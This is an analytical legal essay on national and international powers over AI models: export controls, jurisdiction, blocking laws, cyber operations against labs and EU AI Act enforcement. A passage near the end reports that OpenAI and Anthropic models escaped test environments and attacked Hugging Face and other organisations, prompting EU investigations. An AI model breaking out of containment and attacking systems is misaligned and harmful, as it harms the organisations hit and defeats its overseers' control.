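If models carry protected speech, a licence to release one resembles a film censor's permit. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship law partly because exhibitors might have to wait too long for a court to review a refusal. Mark and Scher derive four requirements for licensing speech from cases like this: clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A content-neutral licence needs fewer safeguards.

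The June order against Fable met none of the four. Lutnick gave no standard and no end date, relied on a statute that exempts most decisions from ordinary review, and left Anthropic to win its access back. Since ECRA still allows constitutional claims, a speech claim was one of the few a challenger could bring. The government would have answered that it was restricting a hacking tool, not anyone's message. That is a good answer for the model's ability to write attack code, but it doesn't explain why the order also kept Canadians from using Fable for ordinary tasks such as drafting a letter.

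Byrne (2026), in *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, objects to compulsory oversight more generally, because in his view software development is protected expression unless the developer means to commit or help a crime. The DVD case shows that courts allow more regulation than that. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, more practically argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Congress could easily add them to the MONITOR Act's approval process, which would give the system a better chance of surviving if courts later decided that weights are speech.

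Officials cannot always avoid these rules by calling a scheme voluntary. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a regulator may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, now vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". A lab would have a strong claim if officials used that threat to make it change its model's political answers, but a much weaker one if they only wanted it to fix a security flaw.

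### Classifying AI research

Research papers are clearly speech, so a government would find it harder to suppress a paper about training methods than to restrict the resulting weights. The usual standard comes from a 1971 case in which the Nixon administration tried and failed to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government could block publication only if it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country. Mark and Scher doubt that the government could yet prove this about AI research.

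The best precedent for secrecy is a 1979 case under the Atomic Energy Act, in which a judge in Wisconsin blocked a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that a nuclear war would end everyone's right to speak. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Officials could cite it against a paper that explained how to get warhead designs out of a model. It would be much harder to justify blocking a paper on training models more cheaply, because the danger would depend on what other people did with the method.

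The government can keep research secret more easily if the researchers agree to secrecy in advance. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's approval, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. Officials could attach similar terms to security clearances, federal grants or access to a government computing cluster. Those terms would not bind researchers at private labs who have never signed such an agreement.

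## What international law allows a state to do about foreign AI

International law lets a state make rules about many things that happen abroad, but almost never lets it enforce them there without the other government's consent. The sovereignty of China and Malaysia therefore limits what an American president can do at Moonshot's offices in Beijing or a data centre in Johor. The First Amendment can protect an American who wants to use Kimi, but it has no bearing on either place.

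### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over people, property and events. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, quotes the definitions in the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars:

- **Prescriptive jurisdiction** is the authority to make law that applies to persons, property or conduct.
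- **Adjudicative jurisdiction** is the authority to apply law to persons or things, mainly through courts and tribunals.
- **Enforcement jurisdiction** is the authority to compel people to comply with law.

The United States prescribes when its Commerce Department requires a Malaysian data centre to get a licence, and adjudicates when a federal judge hears a case against the data centre. It would be enforcing if its agents unplugged the servers in Johor, and for that it would need Malaysia's permission.

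The leading case arose in 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight Turks died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch, and France objected that international law gave Turkey no such power. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), ruled for Turkey. It held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it, but that a state was largely free to apply its laws within its own territory to events abroad.

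Dodge, Roberts and Stephan, who drafted the Restatement's sections on jurisdiction, write in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018) that the strict part of that ruling is still the law. But the freedom to regulate has narrowed, and a state now needs a "genuine connection" with whatever it regulates. This is a rule of customary international law, which consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it.

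Courts have more freedom. Dodge and colleagues conclude that customary international law does not limit which defendants a court may hear cases against, apart from immunities such as those of foreign states. French courts, for example, accept some cases just because the plaintiff is French. Other countries don't protest that this is illegal, but they may refuse to enforce the judgment. Ryngaert thinks custom could impose more limits.

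### Grounds for regulating conduct abroad

Four of the traditional grounds for prescriptive jurisdiction matter most for AI:

- **Territory.** The United States may forbid Nvidia to ship chips from California to Shenzhen.
- **Nationality.** It may forbid an American engineer living in Shenzhen to help a Chinese chip factory.
- **Effects.** It may punish a hacker in Minsk who uses a model to shut down a hospital in Texas, because the attack has a substantial effect on American territory.
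- **Protection of the state.** It may punish foreigners abroad for acts aimed at its security or a few other basic interests, such as spying on its government or counterfeiting its currency.

Two further grounds cover crimes against a state's nationals and a few crimes, such as piracy, that any state may punish.

Several states can have valid grounds for regulating the same conduct. The 1987 version of the Restatement therefore required a state to act reasonably and consider other states' interests. The current version treats reasonableness only as a guide to interpreting American statutes, so an American court can find interference with another country reasonable because it serves a legitimate American interest. Ryngaert agrees that custom does not require courts to balance interests case by case, but argues that general principles such as proportionality and non-intervention still support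 doing so.

### Testing the chip rules

American chip controls combine several kinds of rule, so they don't all have the same legal basis. Dodge (2023), in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, examined the October 2022 controls one by one and found most of them lawful. The table applies the same method to those controls and to the November 2026 rental rule.

| Measure | Best ground | Main difficulty |
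|---|---|---|
| Barring exports from the United States to a company on the Entity List | Territory | None |
| Barring American engineers from helping Chinese chip factories | Nationality | None |
| Barring a Taiwanese foundry from sending chips to China | Protection of the state | The only link may be American tools or software |
| Requiring an American company to get a licence before renting out its chips in Malaysia | Nationality | A subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia is a Malaysian company |
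| Requiring a Malaysian company to get a licence before renting out chips it already owns | Protection of the state | The company, its chips and the rental are all outside the United States |
| Refusing to sell that Malaysian company any more chips | Territory | None |

The foreign direct product rule is the hardest to justify, because it covers chips made abroad. Dodge doubts that the origin of technology creates a genuine connection. Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, argues that the protective principle can justify the rule in theory, though he wants the United States to explain its decisions better.

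Whether national security can justify the rule may depend on the version. *Out of Control*, a 2026 comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, accepts that controls on products with a clear military use can rest on national security. The version for advanced chips covers only chips above certain levels of performance, but the version for certain companies on the Entity List covers almost any product with a remote link to controlled technology. Seagate, a company incorporated in Ireland, used machines in Singapore to coat hard disks and sold the disks to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The disks needed no special licence in themselves, but American officials penalised Seagate because the machines were made with controlled technology. It is hard to see how selling an ordinary hard disk threatens American security.

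The United States has also weakened its security argument. In 2025 it extended the Entity List to tens of thousands of affiliated companies, then suspended the extension as part of a bargain with China. If officials will trade a control for economic concessions, other states have reason to doubt that security required it.

The best evidence for the chip version is that America's allies Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands did not protest against the 2022 rules. Customary international law depends on what states do and accept, so their silence carries some weight, though less than it would if their chip industries could operate without American tools.

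The United States can avoid much of this difficulty by refusing to trade instead of issuing commands. No foreign company has a right to American goods or markets. Officials may therefore tell a Malaysian data centre that it will receive no more chips if it serves Moonshot, even if they have no good basis for fining the data centre. The November rule's warning about "future export restrictions" works this way. In *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Okun and Viterale report that Greg Poling, a Southeast Asia specialist in Washington, summed up the message to such companies as "you can't have Chinese customers, period".

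Financial measures follow the same pattern. The United States may freeze money that Moonshot holds in a New York bank, because the money is on American territory. It has a much weaker basis for punishing a Thai data centre whose only link to the United States is that an American bank cleared Moonshot's dollar payment to it. Dodge argues that clearing alone has no substantial effect in the United States. He adds that sanctions based on clearing alone would also break American law, since IEEPA covers only people and property "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". American prosecutors took a different view when they charged Halkbank, a Turkish state bank, over Iranian oil and gas money.

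### Foreign objections and blocking laws

Allies have not always been silent. In June 1982 President Reagan barred foreign companies from supplying the Soviet Union with oil and gas equipment that used American technology, in order to obstruct a pipeline to western Europe. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) made several arguments that a government could reuse against AI rules:

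- Goods and technology "do not have any nationality", so American jurisdiction does not follow them abroad.
- A company belongs to the country where it is incorporated and has its registered office, even if its owner is American.
- A private contract in which a European company promises to obey American export rules cannot give the United States jurisdiction it otherwise lacks.
- American courts would not enforce similar foreign rules against American companies.

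Britain ordered several companies to ignore the American rules, and a Dutch court told the Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company to deliver its equipment. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

In the 1982 dispute, Reagan relied on a power meant to serve foreign policy, and the European Communities pointed out that he had not even claimed a threat to national security. The Commerce Department does claim such a threat to justify its controls on AI chips.

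Some governments have since passed blocking laws, which forbid people to obey particular foreign measures. The European Union's law, from 1996, lists certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran but not the chip rules. China's system is broader. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations that set out the following procedure, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* and CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026):

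1. Officials consider whether a foreign measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection with the conduct, and whether the measure harms China or its companies.
2. They may announce that the measure is improper. From then on nobody may carry it out, although a company can apply for permission to comply.
3. A Chinese company that loses business because someone complied can sue for damages in a Chinese court.
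4. Officials may order a particular company to stop complying. If it disobeys, they can fine it, restrict its trade and data transfers, or exclude it from government contracts.

When a foreign state restricts trade between Chinese companies and companies in a third country, Chinese officials first use an older set of blocking rules. The November chip rule would probably count as such a restriction, because it stops Malaysian data centres from serving Chinese labs. In May 2026 the commerce ministry used the blocking rules to forbid compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of trading in Iranian oil.

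If the ministry did the same for chips, a Malaysian data centre that dropped Moonshot to keep its American supplies might have to pay Moonshot damages. The threat would be serious mainly for companies with customers or property in China. The ministry has already taken a similar position on other chip rules. In May 2025 it warned that companies carrying out American restrictions on Huawei's chips could be breaking China's sanctions law, Okun and Viterale report.

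China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. But in its April regulations, China claims power over foreign conduct that has an appropriate connection with China. China therefore accepts that a state can regulate conduct abroad, and disputes whether the American connection is strong enough.

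Countries between the two powers have been more cooperative. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government does not enforce other countries' export controls but can help American officials check how companies there use their chips. In June 2025 Singapore helped with such a check at Megaspeed. American officials could lawfully inspect the site only with Singapore's consent.

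### Taking over a foreign-owned company

A state has full jurisdiction over a foreign-owned company on its own soil and may expropriate it. To do so lawfully under customary international law and most investment treaties, the state must act for a public purpose, avoid discrimination, follow a fair procedure and pay compensation. Many treaties also let the foreign owner take the state to arbitration without help from its own government.

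The Dutch government tested the limits of this power with Nexperia, which makes basic chips for cars and had belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech since 2018. In late September 2025 it used an emergency law from 1952 to limit Wingtech's influence, saying it wanted to keep sensitive technology and production from moving to China. The law gave officials control over Nexperia but not ownership. In October a specialised company court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, after claims of mismanagement.

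China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Honda had to halt production of some cars, and other manufacturers looked for other suppliers. China lifted the block after Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and in November the Dutch government gave up its control as a "show of goodwill". But the company's Dutch headquarters and Chinese arm remained divided, each accusing the other of disrupting the business, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended.

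The dispute then spread to courts in both countries. In a Chinese court, Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan (over $1 billion) from Nexperia and others for carrying out the Dutch government's "discriminatory restrictive measures", according to *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (Zhang, 2026). A Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan in assets of Nexperia and a related company, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). Nexperia has sued Wingtech and Zhang in the Netherlands. In November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the order had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

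Wingtech has also been preparing an arbitration case against the Dutch state over losses it puts at more than $8 billion. The claim looks difficult. Wingtech still owns its shares, the government's order lasted less than two months, and tribunals usually require a lasting loss of nearly all of an investment's value before they find indirect expropriation. Onno Hennis, a lawyer quoted in Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*, adds that the court's measures may have caused much of the damage. Wingtech can answer that the effects have lasted, because it lost access to the records of Nexperia's subsidiaries outside China and could no longer include those subsidiaries in its accounts.

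The Dutch government could control the headquarters but not the factory in China. A government would have even less success keeping an AI model from a foreign parent company. If Britain took over a Chinese-owned lab in Cambridge, it would get the lab's computers and any weights stored on them, but the parent might already have a copy of the weights in Shenzhen.

### Taking weights or servers in another country

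A state needs another country's consent to take model weights or servers located there, even if it is only collecting evidence or preventing harm. In 1946 mines off Albania damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The Royal Navy then swept the channel without Albania's permission, partly to secure the mines as evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held that the operation had violated Albania's sovereignty. If American agents entered a data centre in Thailand without its consent to remove Moonshot's servers, the United States would have a weaker case than Britain did, because Thailand would not have harmed it.

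The principle of non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another over matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic system. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had violated this principle by arming rebels in Nicaragua, but not by imposing a trade embargo. Export controls on chips are therefore unlikely to count as unlawful intervention, even if they cause serious economic harm.

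Two defences can excuse an otherwise unlawful act. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for both in 2001, and courts often cite them.

**Countermeasures** let a state suspend its own obligations to make another state stop breaking the law. The injured state must normally first offer to negotiate and demand that the other stop, although it can act at once if the matter is urgent. Its response must be proportionate, temporary and, where possible, reversible, and it can't use force. If the Chinese government sabotaged an American training run, the United States might temporarily disable the servers that launched the attack. But it could not respond this way to every theft of a model. Moonshot is a private company, so when it distils Claude through thousands of accounts in breach of Anthropic's terms, China is responsible only if it directed or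 adopted the conduct.

**Necessity** excuses an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously damage another state's essential interests or amount to aggression. A government might invoke necessity to disable a foreign model it believed was about to cause a catastrophe. In 1997 the ICJ rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube because of environmental risks. The court accepted that a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but found Hungary's fears too uncertain. Few forecasts about AI would meet that standard, although evidence that a particular model was already attacking a power grid might.

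### Cyber operations against a foreign lab

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. It does not mention computers. Under the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide written by international experts at the invitation of a NATO-linked centre in Estonia, whether a cyber operation counts as force depends on how its scale and effects compare with those of a physical attack.

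Under that test, secretly copying a lab's weights is espionage rather than force. International law does not clearly prohibit espionage, but many governments think that hacking into a server on their territory violates their sovereignty. Britain has taken the narrower view that sovereignty is not a separate rule restricting cyber operations. Wiping the weights is harder to classify because nothing physical breaks. Most states would probably treat it as unlawful interference, and some might call it force if the economic damage were large enough.

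A missile strike on a data centre would plainly be a use of force, and making its cooling system fail so that thousands of chips burned out very likely would be too. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed about 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran. Experts agreed in the *Tallinn Manual* that it was a use of force.

Self-defence would rarely justify any of these operations. Training a powerful model is not an armed attack, even if the model could later help an army. A state claiming self-defence would need to show that an armed attack was under way or, on a widely held but disputed view, imminent.

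### Security exceptions in trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) also promise not to restrict most trade in goods. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) makes an exception for "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials or supplies for the military, or be taken in wartime or another "emergency in international relations".

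The United States has long argued that each country judges for itself whether the security exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In a 2019 ruling on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory, a panel accepted that a country largely decides what its security interests are and what they require, but held that it must do so in good faith and can't simply relabel a trade interest as a security one. The panel itself decided whether an emergency existed, and found that the conflict between the two countries since 2014 was one. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, because the problems the United States described were not serious enough to be an emergency.

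American chip controls have a reasonable defence under the military category, which includes goods that supply armed forces "directly or indirectly". An emergency would be harder to show, because Trump and Xi held three summits in 2026 and the two countries had a trade truce. The United States also allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in return for a 25% tariff, which makes it harder to argue in good faith that selling these chips endangers the country.

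A ban on a foreign chatbot or cloud service would fall under a separate agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Article XIV *bis* of GATS has nearly the same security exception, so a panel would probably read it the same way. But a country needs the exception only if its ban breaks a GATS rule, and many of those rules apply only to services the country has agreed to open to foreign competition.

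### Who can enforce these rules

International law has no general police force, and the rules that limit states most are often the hardest to enforce.

| Rule | Who can bring a claim | Where | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on jurisdiction, intervention and force | Another state | ICJ | Both states must accept the court's authority, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s |
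| Protection from expropriation | The foreign investor | Arbitration | There must be a treaty, and the winner may have to find state property it can seize |
| GATT and GATS | Another WTO member | WTO panel | The loser can appeal to a body that has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019 |
| A state's export controls | That state | Its own agencies and courts | The state can punish only people and property within its reach |
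| A blocking law | The state that passed it and, in some systems, injured companies | Its own courts | The company that complied may have nothing there to seize |

The Security Council can order sanctions or force, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a decision.

American courts try to interpret unclear statutes consistently with international law, a principle from the 1804 *Charming Betsy* case. *Out of Control* uses this principle to argue that ECRA does not authorise the broadest version of the foreign direct product rule. But Congress can override international law domestically if it does so clearly, and *Out of Control* rates a company's chances in court as low in any case.

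### A model in an ally's data centre

Suppose an American lab runs a model in a data centre near Frankfurt, and German hospitals use the model to read scans. The US government decides the model is too dangerous to leave abroad and orders the lab to shut it down, delete the weights and ship the chips home.

The United States may give the lab this order because the lab is American, and can punish it at home for disobeying. The lab's engineers in San Francisco could then delete the weights remotely. Congress did something similar in 2018 when it required American technology companies to hand over customer data under their control even if they stored it abroad. But if American officials logged into the servers and deleted the weights themselves, Germany could object that they had exercised state power on its territory.

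The order is weaker if a German subsidiary runs the service, because the subsidiary is a German company. The US government can tell the parent to make the subsidiary comply, but a German court may block this. In 1965 the United States ordered the American company Fruehauf to make its French subsidiary cancel a sale of truck trailers bound for China. A French court appointed an administrator to run the subsidiary for three months and complete the sale. A German court could try something similar to keep the hospitals' service going, and the parent might then face penalties in America for something it could no longer prevent. If an unrelated German company owned the chips, the United States would have no good basis for ordering that company to send them back.

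Germany would have few claims against the United States over the model itself. The American order applies to an American company, and international law recognises nationality as a basis for jurisdiction. Trade law mainly restrains governments from keeping out foreign products or restricting exports of goods, and withdrawing an online service does neither. The hospitals could sue the lab for breach of contract, but many contracts excuse a supplier that has to obey a government order.

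Germany's main problem would be speed. Its courts might take days to order the lab to keep the service running, while the lab could delete the weights within minutes. Germany could reduce this risk in advance by requiring hospitals to use models whose weights a German trustee also holds. But exporting that copy might need an American licence, which Washington could refuse.

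## What other governments can do about American models

Most countries have no frontier developer and few advanced chips. Their governments cannot compel a leading lab to work for them or seize its weights, but they can decide whether it may sell to people in their territory. The European Union has used that power to pass the most detailed law.

### How the EU reaches a foreign developer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" or elsewhere. Lawmakers kept this wording when they amended the Act in July, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

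Under the EU's AI Act, a company can place a model on the market without selling it. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, counts offering it as a download, a cloud service, a website chatbot or a phone app, according to the law firm Freshfields. An American lab with no European office therefore comes under the Act once it offers its chatbot to people in the EU. It must also appoint a representative there, The Next Web reports.

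A lab can also come under the EU AI Act through its customers. If it supplies a model to a firm that offers the model in Europe, the lab has to comply unless it has "clearly and unequivocally prohibited" distribution and use there, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). The law firm Weil advises American developers who want to avoid the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts. Meta's 2025 terms for its Llama 4 models similarly withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models.

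Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting order.

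### The Commission's powers since August 2026

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act sets out most of the Commission's powers, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the procedures.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents and answers | The demand must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
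| Evaluation | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it | The access must suit the aims of the evaluation |
| Corrective measures | Request that a developer reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Urgent measures | Keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings | A risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act |
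| Fines | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent |

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can only "request" that a developer withdraw a model. But Article 101 lets it fine a developer that ignores the request, withholds information or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

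During an evaluation, European Commission officials can ask for a model's source code, weights and any access that the lab's own employees have. They can also make the lab turn off logs of the testers' activity. This power is for testing and doesn't entitle the Commission to use the model for its own work. American officials have no comparable power, since review under the June order is voluntary and the Defense Production Act is a weak basis for demanding weights.

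The technology industry objected to the draft of these procedures. CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) called the access "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate" and wanted officials to show a "direct and immediate" risk before taking urgent measures. The final regulation ties access to the aims of the evaluation, but that access can still cover weights and source code. It also allows urgent measures without the stricter proof of risk that the trade association wanted.

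A developer facing an EU fine has much better protection than Anthropic had in June, when it got less than 90 minutes to obey Lutnick's letter. The Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Urgent measures are more like Lutnick's letter because the regulation sets no minimum time for a reply, although EU law's general right to be heard would still apply.

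In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One group of requests, about safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

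### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

During the summer OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

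Officials wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies can argue that the Act does not apply to tests. Article 2(8), as quoted by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes models that developers build and use only for scientific research. Huijts concludes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the Act generally does not cover internal research models or tests before release.

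A Commission official has suggested that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This is a sensible aim for a safety law, but the text gives it little support. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a lab whose model breaks into someone's server has not supplied it to anyone.

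The Commission has a better argument if the lab was already using the model for ordinary work. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reads the scientific exemption narrowly, because research is not the "sole purpose" of a model that also helps to develop commercial products. Pistillo compares the Act with EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. If judges accepted the comparison, a lab would struggle to claim that a test was controlled if its model reached the internet from it.

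The exemption for testing before release is the companies' stronger defence, and it may depend on who was using the model and where. Under the Act, a developer can put an AI system into service by supplying it for its "own use in the Union", and a model built into such a system counts as being on the market. The Act might therefore already cover an unreleased model that engineers in a lab's Dublin office used every day to write code, but the Commission would have a much weaker case if only staff in San Francisco used it.

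*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. That helps OpenAI, because the European duties attach to models on sale there, though they cover such a model's whole life, including its development before release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but might not require reports of future ones.

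The companies could still face fines even if they won the argument about testing. Both sell other models in Europe, and Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". The Commission also has to consider how the US government would react, because Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

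### Approval in China and an emergency order in Italy

China controls public AI services mainly before they launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, after the first approvals. The rules do not cover models that companies use only internally. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can tell other agencies to block it.

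China's approval system resembles the one in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, although Chinese officials also judge political content. It gives foreign companies a reason to use a local model. Apple offers ChatGPT on iPhones elsewhere, but in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said Apple would use Alibaba's AI on iPhones in China. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so Beijing has had no need to punish it.

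China can also stop its own technology from leaving the country. In August 2020, weeks after Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, so ByteDance needed a Chinese licence to sell TikTok's algorithm. A similar listing could stop a Chinese lab from publishing its next model's weights, but it would give Beijing no power over an American model.

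Italy acted against ChatGPT without an AI law. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using such data in training, told people too little about it and did not check users' ages. The order did not mention banning software, but a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then added an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. It restored the service on 28 April.

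The Garante could act alone because OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time. Once a company has its main base in one EU country, that country's authority normally leads, so opening an office in Dublin can protect a lab from sudden orders from authorities elsewhere in the EU.

The same approach worked less well against DeepSeek. In January 2025 the Garante ordered its Chinese operators to stop processing Italians' data, after they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The order could not remove DeepSeek's published weights from circulation.

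### When Washington cut off two models

A foreign government can threaten to exclude a lab only if the lab is otherwise free to serve its market. During the 18-day cut-off in June 2026, Anthropic could not give foreigners access to Fable or Mythos without American permission. The EU had sought access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web.

Suppose the Commission demanded access to a model's weights and the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to share them with foreigners. Anthropic could argue that it had not broken European law intentionally or negligently, because American law left it no choice. It might also withdraw the model from Europe, which would end most of the conflict but leave European customers without it.

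Foreign customers could not avoid the order by moving their work. ICTRecht's *Export ban on Mythos and Fable 5* warned during the cut-off that European businesses could not get around it through American subsidiaries, because the order depended on a user's nationality. Running the model in a European data centre would not have helped either.

A lawsuit in the United States was also unlikely to succeed. A wholly foreign customer would have faced the same limits on judicial review as Legion, and would probably have had no constitutional claim. Organisations that Lutnick named regained access to Mythos first, so a foreign government's most effective response may have been to persuade Washington to add its agencies to the list.

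HSF Kramer advised businesses to review their supplier contracts and prepare for the sudden loss of important AI tools. A contract cannot make an American company break export law, but it can require prompt notice, refunds and the return of data, and it can let the customer leave without penalty. Customers can also design their software so that they can switch models. Lutnick's order named only two models, so customers could fall back on older versions of Claude or a competitor's product. Switching suppliers completely may take months, far longer than the cut-off lasted.

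A government could reduce the risk further by supporting a domestic model. France has Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, and Swiss public universities released an open model called Apertus in September 2025. Such projects give a country engineers who can maintain a model without American permission. But a developer in Paris still trains on American chips, so Washington could slow its next model even if it could not switch off the current one. Customers outside Europe would also depend on European export law. ICTRecht notes that under EU rules, giving someone abroad login details for a controlled item on a European server can count as an export.

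Open weights are the best protection for a service that must keep running. If a Dutch hospital had been running Kimi on its own computers, neither Lutnick nor Moonshot could have turned it off. The hospital would have to pay for the hardware, accept a model that might be weaker than Fable, and check it for flaws that a Chinese developer might have hidden. That seems worthwhile for essential services, at least as a backup.

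### Why market access is the main lever

A government that hosts neither the developer nor the chips has little to withhold from a foreign lab except access to its market. It can regulate its own hospitals, banks, app stores, and payment and internet providers to make it hard for the lab to earn money there. This gives the lab a financial reason to comply, whereas its home government could use police or courts to compel it.

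A government's leverage over a foreign lab depends on the size of its market. If a lab earns €4 billion of its €20 billion turnover in the EU, it would rather pay a €600 million fine than leave. If it earns €40 million in a small country whose regulator demands changes costing €100 million, it will probably leave unless larger countries want the same changes. Small countries therefore gain a great deal by regulating together, as the EU's members do.

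Blocking an American model also hurts the people a government is trying to protect. Officials who block a model that doctors use have to find a replacement, and the threat to block it becomes less believable as more public services depend on it. The United States can retaliate with tariffs on goods unrelated to AI, such as cars.

A government's control over access to its market gives it the least power over labs that do not want to sell there and over unreleased models. If an experimental model in San Francisco hacked into a hospital's computers in Lyon, banning its developer from Europe would punish the company but would not have contained the model. French prosecutors could investigate the attack, but they would need American help to search the lab.
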